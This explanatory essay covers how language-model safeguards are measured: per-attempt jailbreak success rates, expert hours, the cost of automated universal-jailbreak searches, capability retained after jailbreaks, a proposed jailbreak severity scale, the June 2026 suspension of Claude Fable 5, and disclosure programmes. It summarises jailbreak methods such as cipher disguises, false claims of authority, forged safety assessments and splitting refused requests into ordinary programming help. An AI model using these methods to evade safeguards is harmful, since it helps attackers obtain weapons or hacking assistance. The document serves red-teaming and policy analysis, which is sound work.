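The tank factory could put its residual risk at $500 a year because it had estimates of how often an intruder would succeed and how much a flood would cost. No developer can do the same for a language model, because nobody knows how many people will try to misuse it, how many will succeed, or how much damage they will do with the answers. Testers can measure only how hard it is to get past the safeguards and how useful the model is to someone who does. They use four main measures.

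| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | How often does one try get a harmful answer? | How many tries an attacker gets |
| Expert time | How long does a skilled tester need to find a jailbreak? | Computing costs, and how a beginner would fare |
| Money | What does an automated search for a jailbreak cost? | The attacker's time and the cost of building the tools |
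| Capability kept | How good are a jailbroken model's answers? | Whether the jailbreak gets past the safeguards at all |

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first three. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a safety index that avoids this by also testing models on harmless requests about the same subjects, though it gives more weight to refusals of harmful ones.

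### What 1.4% per attempt means

Gray Swan tests AI models and runs public contests to break them. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, the chance is 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%.

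An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 1.4% per attempt, 50 attempts give 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51%. The attacker needs 213 attempts for a 95% chance.

| Success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 50 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 45% |
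| 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| 5.7% | 44% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

A model with a 5.7% attack success rate is four times as likely to be broken on a single attempt as one with a 1.4% rate, but the two are almost equally vulnerable to an attacker who can make 200 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some attackers are much better than others. In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. If every message had the same independent chance of success, someone who sent 50 would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once, and the average participant sent almost 1,300. Many people may have given up after a few messages, but differences in skill probably explain much of the gap.

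Because of such differences, the average success rate alone can't show how many attackers will eventually succeed. Suppose a tenth of attackers succeed on 14% of their attempts and the rest never do. The average is still 1.4%, but after 50 attempts each, only about 10% of attackers have succeeded, compared with the 51% that the formula predicts. The lower figure is not very reassuring, because nearly all of the skilled tenth succeed and any of them can publish the method.

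Attackers also learn from their failures, as in Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, so the formula underestimates their chance of success. But if the developer closes an account after ten failed attempts, the attacker's chance stays at 13% unless they can open another.

Testers don't agree on what counts as an attempt. In Gray Swan's contests, each message counts, so a conversation of ten messages is ten attempts. A contest the company ran with the UK AI Security Institute had 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). The rate had fallen to 2.8% by November 2026 in a later contest, but that contest used different models and tasks, so the fall is not evidence of progress. Rates in the later contest ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

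Some results show only whether a model ever failed. CAISI helped analyse a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models, an average of about 19,000 attempts per model. Every model failed at least once. But a model that failed only once in 5,000 attempts would still have had a 98% chance of failing at least once, so the result cannot distinguish a well-protected model from a poorly protected one.

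### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. Its testers found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards they attacked, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. Because every system the testers attacked eventually failed, the institute records how long an expert takes to break each one.

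The AI Security Institute's inaugural report compared two unnamed models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Getting past the first model's safeguards took 10 minutes, because the tester could use a weakness that was already public. The second model took more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an improvement "between model generations". That description is too broad, because the comparison covers only two models and one subject, and biological misuse is among the subjects that developers defend best.

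Other subjects are much less well protected. Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, puts the time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In some cases, UK AISI got an answer to a malicious request without any jailbreak. It suggests that protection differs between subjects because developers build some classifiers for a single subject, and because subjects with few innocent uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary customers.

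The institute has continued to break newer models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. On another system, which the article does not name, the team used an algorithm that sent thousands of prompts until the model gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. Neither result is directly comparable with the seven hours in the earlier test, because the subjects differ and an expert can do much more in an hour when a program automates most of the work.

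Seven hours is a working day for a professional criminal, but it may deter someone acting on impulse. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack. However, a novice can use an attack that an expert has already shared, so the time an expert needs matters most for jailbreaks that stay private or that developers fix quickly.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* expresses the difficulty of jailbreaking a model in dollars. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Some can carry a harmful request by themselves, and others disguise it or make a refusal less likely. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced tester put together.

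The researchers tested the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions with little innocent use, and half were openly malicious. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and continued only where it worked on at least half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 more requests, then on all 72. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 (75%).

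| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200, if one exists |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. Someone with similar experience would probably need only one or two tries to find one. Even without a jailbreak, Grok answered 15 of the 180 technical requests at least once when the researchers asked each one ten times in plain words. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Fable 5 answered none.

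The prices depend heavily on the method of calculation. The $58 is an average, the cost of the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. By that method, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to check that it is reliable. The full *AI Security Leaderboard* also estimates the cost for such an attacker, and treats ten variations on one trick as little better than a single jailbreak. This raises the price for the same model and domain to $206. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

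The $14,200 for the two stronger models is a statistical lower bound. The researchers tested a random sample of 1,000 combinations and found none that worked. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a sample of that size would contain no successes about 5% of the time, so the researchers could be 95% confident that the true share was below 3 in 1,000. They converted that share into a minimum cost. The bound therefore depends on how much they searched, and it is the same for biological weapons on Grok and Gemini, where the random search also found nothing.

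The bound also applies only to this way of searching. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, because running them on every request would have cost too much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol shows that other methods can succeed where this one failed. Seven hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour would come to about $1,050, far below the bound.

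Developers can afford to search much harder. OpenAI reports in *GPT-5.6*, its safety document for that model, that it spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would be about $1 million, more than 70 times FAR.AI's bound.

Grading errors probably make FAR.AI's counts too low. An answer counted as a successful jailbreak only if all three automated graders passed it. Compared with human judgments of 600 answers, the graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76%, barely enough to count as universal. In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so a jailbreak that always worked might score 67% and not count as universal.

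The errors are probably not spread so evenly. Some of the expert's combinations passed the 75% mark in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Random search failed to find a universal biology jailbreak in Grok 4.5, but this is weaker evidence of security than it appears.

Test designers also have to choose which attacks to include. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses only published techniques, at least one from each of eight categories, and keeps its selection secret. Secrecy stops developers from preparing for those attacks, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how difficult the test is. FAR.AI's researchers rewrote most of the jailbreaks they used, because FAR.AI expects published jailbreaks to be less effective in their original wording once companies block the ones that circulate widely.

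Results can also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its biology test changed from one day to the next, which suggests that companies were adjusting their safeguards. FAR.AI tested its four models in June and July 2026, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

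A jailbreak can get past the safeguards but make the model's answer worse. For example, if an attacker disguises a chemistry question in a complicated code, the model may spend so much effort decoding it that it gets the chemistry wrong. Researchers call this loss of quality the *jailbreak tax*. Cunningham and colleagues found a large jailbreak tax in Claude Opus 4.

The loss of capability that jailbreaks cause is shrinking. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, either for Anthropic's prize programme or for government testing centres. For each jailbreak, the paper used the best result from ten ways of asking the questions, since a determined attacker would do the same.

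When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length. If both normally answered 80 out of 100 questions correctly, the jailbroken Haiku would get about 54 right and the jailbroken Opus about 74. On every set of questions, Opus 4.6 did better with a jailbreak than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

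Much of the improvement comes from decoding. Nineteen of the jailbreaks disguise the question with a cipher, which weaker models often fail to decode, whereas stronger models can decode it and still have enough capacity left to answer. Developers therefore can't expect a disguise that degrades the current model's answers to do the same to the next model's.

The most effective attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, uses an automated search to find text that misleads the classifier, and leaves the question itself unchanged. It lowered Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%. When Zhu and colleagues combined it with 25 harmful biology requests, 92–100% of the exchanges got past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model. Most other jailbreaks did not evade the classifiers, and those that did often reduced the model's ability more. FAR.AI left Boundary Point Jailbreaking and other adaptive attacks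 out of its leaderboard, so Fable 5's clean result there does not show how well it would resist this attack.

All four authors work for Anthropic, which had more to gain from the opposite finding. They advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable when arguing that the model is safe to release. But they tested only Claude models, and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones.

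Jailbreaks may still substantially reduce a model's performance on longer tasks. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that required the most reasoning and 12% on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary test of a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. A jailbroken model may therefore be almost as useful as before for finding a fact, but less useful for carrying out a long series of steps.

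How hard a safeguard is to bypass and how well the model performs after a bypass can change in opposite directions, so measuring only one is not enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report both.

### Models with no outer protections

These measurements mean less for an open-weight model, which anyone can run without the developer's outer protections. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Removing dangerous material from the training data may help, because a model cannot provide information it never learned, but UK AISI regards the evidence as early. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models on its own computers with no safety classifiers. This is the right comparison because a motivated attacker could do the same.

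In *Security Stress Test*, a study for FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried three jailbreaks on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

| Jailbreak | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, unchanged | 15 minutes | 100% |
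| A false claim of special authority | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| A forged safety assessment placed in the model's answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its perfect record on direct requests did not show that it was secure. DeepSeek had apparently not fixed a weakness that people had already shared on social media.

Struppek and colleagues ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added classifiers, so the result shows that the hosted version was also poorly protected.

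FAR.AI later used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to help write the requests for its leaderboard and to produce sample answers for grading. If Fable 5 refuses such a request, a person can therefore get some answer elsewhere, though nobody checked whether the samples would work in practice. The extra danger from jailbreaking Fable 5 depends on how much more its answer would help that person than DeepSeek's.

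That difference narrows with time. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the most capable models. If this lag stayed the same, a dangerous ability that appeared in a well-protected model in January would be available without protection by September. UK AISI calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments and companies can use it to prepare. Safeguards on hosted models would still be valuable, but they would postpone some of the risk without removing it.

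### From a harmful answer to harm

A test of safeguards usually covers only the first step toward severe harm, which is getting the model to answer. An attacker who got a model to describe how to grow a dangerous virus would still need the description to be correct, the skill to follow it, the materials and equipment, and a way to avoid being caught. OpenAI likewise treats severe harm as the end of a chain of successful steps.

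UK AISI warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the institute does not measure whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. FAR.AI's graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* adds that tests of a model's biological knowledge almost always miss practical difficulties, so even a perfect score leaves the danger uncertain. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends asking how much a model changes what a particular attacker could achieve with their existing skills and resources.

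UK AISI asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). An odds ratio of 4.7 means that if 10% of the internet group succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, but the institute also reports that novices with access to a model can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks.

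Real cases are harder to interpret. *AI Security Leaderboard* cites research on the terrorist group Boko Haram's use of leading models and the case of a man who used AI to plan an explosion in Las Vegas. These cases show that dangerous people use AI, but not that they needed a jailbreak or would have failed without the model. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, describes four covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The chatbots first refused, but the testers eventually obtained information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and the testers did not carry out the plans.

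The likelihood of harm is much less certain than the success rate of a jailbreak. If a developer makes a jailbreak take ten times as much effort, an attack does not necessarily become ten times less likely. The attackers who give up may be the ones who would have failed anyway, and the rest may switch to another model.

### The industrial record

Owners of industrial equipment have decades of incidents to learn from. Two statistics seem to correspond to the tests on language models: the share of flaws published each year that have no patch, and the number of incidents that investigators trace to old equipment. Both have serious weaknesses as measures of risk.

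The share of reported flaws that vendors cannot fix depends on which flaws reach the public record, and the cases of Yokogawa and ProConOS show how incomplete that record can be. Vendors may be least willing to publish the flaws they cannot fix, which would make the share look too low. The share would also fall if researchers reported many small bugs that vendors could easily patch, even if every old controller stayed in service.

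Protocols with no authentication accounted for 16% of the original 56 vulnerabilities in Forescout's OT:ICEFALL. Forescout was looking for insecure designs, so this figure can't serve as an estimate for all industrial flaws published in a year.

Tracing an incident to old equipment requires a judgement about causes. An investigator could attribute the attack on the Polish heat plant to the firewall, the private mobile network or the controller's default password. Stuxnet needed both weak control equipment and people to carry it across the air gap. The definition of an old-equipment failure determines whether a count of incidents includes such cases.

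The industrial record is still better in one respect, because it includes consequences, such as the sewage spill in Australia. Investigators can inspect a damaged plant, but if someone causes damage using a model's answer months later, there may be nothing to connect it to the conversation.

Industrial experience also suggests that ease of attack is a poor guide to how often harm occurs. Thousands of insecure controllers are reachable from the internet, yet their owners do not suffer constant disasters. Besides access, an intruder needs a reason to attack a particular plant and enough knowledge of it to cause serious harm. Someone who jailbreaks a language model may often need the same two things, although a capable model, unlike an old controller, can supply some of the missing knowledge.

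Comparing the industrial rates directly with those for language models would be misleading. An industrial incident affects a particular plant, while a universal jailbreak may work for every user of a hosted model until the developer blocks it. Industrial figures also leave out attacks that owners never notice or report, and the attacks counted in model tests come from people who are trying to help. The two records do allow a rough comparison of how long a known weakness stays open. OpenAI fixed the attack on ChatGPT Agent within one business day. An old controller may keep its flaw for another decade, and a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro may keep its flaws for as long as anyone runs it.

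## Deciding to accept, restrict or withdraw

Once protections are in place and someone has estimated the remaining risk, the person responsible for a flawed component can accept that risk, restrict how people use the component, or withdraw it from service. The tank factory accepted an expected loss of $500 a year. In June 2026 the US government judged the risk from Claude Fable 5 unacceptable, then reversed that judgment 18 days later.

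### How owners decide about a flaw that will stay

Security teams usually begin with a severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easy it is to exploit and how much damage that would do. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within one system, the base score is the sum of two numbers, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

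exploitability = 8.22 × V × K × P × U

C, I and A measure damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for low damage or 0.56 for high damage. V depends on where the attacker has to be, and is 0.85 if they can attack across a network and 0.2 if they must touch the device. K, P and U depend on the attack's complexity, the privileges it requires and whether it needs a victim's help.

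An intruder who sends commands to the factory's pump controller learns no secrets but can ruin its operation, so confidentiality (C) is 0, and integrity (I) and availability (A) are both 0.56. That gives an impact of 5.2. The attack works over the network, is simple, and needs neither a password nor a user's help, which gives an exploitability of 3.9. Together they give a CVSS score of 9.1, which is rated "critical". If the attack required physical access to the controller, the score would fall to 6.1, which is "medium".

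Whether a patch exists makes little difference to the score. An optional adjustment in version 3.1 lowers it by 5% when the maker has released an official fix, which would reduce the pump's score from 9.1 to 8.7.

The base score also describes only the flaw, so it is the same whether the controller fills a water tank or a tank of acid, and whether or not a firewall protects it. Owners can adjust the score for their circumstances, but most organisations never did, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article by a security practitioner. The score also does not show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit it within 30 days, and Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines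 on CVSS and now uses a method that accounts for exploitation and exposure.

Scores can help rank flaws, but a person has to accept the risk. In US federal agencies that person is the *authorising official*, a senior manager who decides whether a system may operate and answers for the consequences. At the factory, the plant manager might sign a one-page record that describes the missing identity check, the firewall and the float valve, gives the expected loss of $500 a year, and requires a new decision after 12 months or whenever anyone changes the network. The signature matters because the engineer who understands the flaw often has no budget to replace the controller, and the manager who does may not know about the flaw.

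The law may limit which risks a manager can accept when people could get hurt. British employers must reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court ruling, an employer can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose an overflowing tank could injure someone, and an extra sensor costing $2,000 a year would prevent injuries valued at $1,000 a year. The sensor would fail an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, but the law would probably still require it, because a cost of twice the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate.

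Governments sometimes take the decision away from the owner. In February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders civilian federal agencies to find unsupported devices at the edge of their networks, such as routers and firewalls, and gives the agencies up to 18 months to remove them. Attackers can reach these devices from the internet, and the manufacturers no longer fix newly discovered flaws, so the risk of keeping one grows each year. The owner of an old pump controller deep inside a plant can still choose to keep it, because it is not an edge device.

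### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Nobody had an equivalent of CVSS for jailbreaks when the government acted against Fable 5. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which assessors use to score a jailbreak on four axes. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations powerful models for cyber defence.

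| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The output significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it took months of specialist work, and the finder kept it confidential | It is already public |

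The sum of the scores gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example of each extreme. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of SQL injection that anyone could find in a tutorial is CJS-0.

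Assessors can raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. One reason to raise it is that a single output is dangerous by itself, such as one that reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. Another is that the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others that are still open. A third is that no near-term mitigation exists because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch.

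The lack of a fix therefore matters more here than in CVSS, where it changes the score by a few per cent. But the rule applies to individual jailbreaks, most of which developers can block within days or weeks. New jailbreaks will keep appearing, though this does not raise the level of any individual jailbreak.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software that let attackers run their own code on a huge number of servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been very large. If a jailbroken model does exactly the same thing today, the gain is zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

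The 2021 case also shows why assessors need the power to raise a level. If the jailbreak had found only Log4Shell, it would have scored 0 for breadth, and its total would have been lower even though Log4Shell was one of the most serious software flaws in years.

Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense for deciding which one to fix first, but a low rating means only that the jailbreak adds little danger, and the total danger may still be rising. If a company releases an open-weight model that finds a certain kind of flaw, a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a well-protected model may drop to CJS-0 the same day, even though attackers are now better equipped.

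Resilient Cyber calls the four axes a solid foundation but has two main objections. The scale ignores where the model is deployed, so the same jailbreak would get the same rating in a customer-service chatbot and in an agent with control of a company's servers. And a scale maintained by the companies whose models it rates will have trouble earning trust. The article would prefer a home at an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. (The author is a founding member of that project.)

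The objection about deployment is strongest for prompt injection, where the harm depends on what the victim's agent can reach. It matters less for the case the scale was designed for, a user who wants hacking help from a general-purpose model and can run the results on their own computer. The objection about ownership is harder to answer. The rule against lowering a level helps somewhat, but it applies only after the axes are scored, so a developer can still lower the result by scoring its own capability gain as 1 when an outsider would say 3.

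By November the effort had moved to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. That June, its executive director had told a congressional subcommittee that its six member firms were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble axes in the July draft.

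Six companies making a proposal together are harder to accuse of writing rules to suit one firm. A joint proposal also makes it less likely that every developer will invent its own scale, which Resilient Cyber considered the worst outcome. But the companies are still writing the scale that will be used to rate them. The six also do not include the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models or xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to jailbreak of the four models that FAR.AI tested.

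### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 is an example of such a decision made without an agreed scale. The account of the hours before the suspension comes mainly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, which relied largely on unnamed sources in the government and close to the company.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
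| June 11, evening | Amazon tells administration officials that its researchers have jailbroken the model; at least five other companies call that evening or the next morning |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat but no details (according to a source at the company) |
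| June 12, about 5:30 p.m. | A White House letter places both models under export controls |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The controls barred every foreign national from using the models, including citizens of allied countries, those living in the United States, and many Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

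Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and Willison (2026) quotes her description of the test. The researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then got similar information by asking for ordinary programming help, and converted the output by hand, in several steps, into scripts that test whether a fix works.

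Officials gave Axios two reasons for the controls, the model's strength and Anthropic's conduct. They did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none had reached the level of Mythos. They wanted any model that did reach that level to go through the administration first so that the government could prepare its defences. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the controls would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

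Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other models could do the same. In its later tests, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the same exploit demonstration, and the company concluded that the technique had reached only its safety margin. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody had objected.

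Moussouris thought the response was "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She argued that defenders need AI to find and repair flaws, and will not keep up with attackers if models can't help. She later wrote that the controls harmed American cyber defence, and Willison agreed. Both are respected in the field, though Anthropic chose to show Moussouris the report. Nobody with a comparable reputation has publicly argued the opposite from the same evidence.

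The case for suspending the model would probably rest on uncertainty about whether a worse jailbreak would follow. A company had just released the strongest hacking model in general use, and outsiders had got past part of its safeguards within three days. Suspending a hosted model is also reversible, while the damage from a serious cyberattack may not be. On those grounds, a pause of a few days for testing would have been reasonable.

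The export controls did not address this worry well. They sorted users by nationality, which has little to do with whether someone would misuse a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic lost access. The controls also covered Mythos 5, which only approved defenders could use.

The terms of Fable 5's return also raise a problem for the government's position. By June 30 Anthropic had its new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises may help with future models, but a classifier aimed at one technique does little about undiscovered jailbreaks. If the risk of undiscovered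 jailbreaks justified withdrawing Fable 5 on June 12, most of that risk remained on July 1.

Officials did have better evidence by then. CAISI had tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, thought highly of both the old and the new ones. (Resilient Cyber also says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement does not claim this.) If CAISI did think highly of the old safeguards, the original withdrawal looks harder to justify, at least as a response to this jailbreak.

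Anthropic could have restricted the model by sending every cybersecurity request to its older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while CAISI examined the report. Other users could have continued their work as before. Similarly, a factory that discovers a new way to reach its pump controller can disconnect the remote link and run the pump by hand. Instead, Anthropic resisted withdrawing the model, and the government then shut it down completely. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", because other companies would now avoid crossing the White House.

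### Holding back the next model

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

Waiting before release is much less disruptive than withdrawing a model later, because no customer has built anything on it. In June, people lost access within hours to a tool they were using. Waiting is also the only way to withhold an open-weight model, since nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it. The pause has the weakness of any voluntary measure, because the company that loses sales by waiting also judges when the filters are good enough. It covers only general release, so it doesn't by itself prevent Anthropic from supplying a model to selected organisations, as it did with Mythos 5.

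### Who finds out about a jailbreak

A manager cannot knowingly accept a risk that nobody has reported. Owners of industrial equipment have had this problem for years, because vendors sometimes do not disclose flaws they cannot fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a similar problem with jailbreaks. In August 2026 they found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way for outsiders to report one. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

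Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products, where users have no room to explain how a jailbreak works and no assurance that anyone will act. xAI offers an email address for reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak and received only an automated response. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon.

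Even the better programmes restrict what researchers can say. To report a jailbreak involving chemical or biological weapons to OpenAI or Anthropic, a researcher must be admitted to the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can stop them discussing even jailbreaks the company has fixed. The agreements also leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn other companies whose models have the same jailbreak. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 requires no such agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing, but it doesn't pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the suspension, since chemical and biological weapons are hardly a smaller risk.

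Companies have a good reason to want some secrecy, because a criminal can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. They also have self-serving reasons, since a successful jailbreak embarrasses a company that advertises its safeguards, and a record that the company knew of a danger could help people who later sue it. Developers grade the severity of reports themselves, often by unpublished rules. FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, says that companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity and set their own deadlines for fixes.

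Software security settled on a compromise decades ago. A researcher tells the vendor, keeps the flaw secret for a few months while the vendor prepares a fix, and then publishes. Since 1988 CERT/CC has coordinated this process when a flaw affects several vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would:

- receive reports all year and grade them by a common standard;
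- notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time;
- set a limited period of secrecy for developers to prepare a fix;
- pay and credit the researcher, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix.

Parts of this already exist. In March 2025, Frontier Model Forum members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, and the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems directly to CERT/CC.

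A clearinghouse would be a tempting target because it would hold working jailbreaks for the most capable models. The period of secrecy is also based on the assumption that a fix will be ready when it ends. That is reasonable for a hosted model, but a fix may never come for an open-weight model, as with the start-up code in an iPhone X. Wetzels and colleagues' case for disclosing industrial flaws that have no patch also applies to open-weight models.

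### Who bears the risk

A plant manager who approves the continued use of an old controller accepts a risk that falls largely on the plant, which pays for the damage if a tank overflows. When a developer releases a model with known weaknesses, the risk falls mainly on others who never agreed to it, such as a hospital that a criminal attacks with the model's help.

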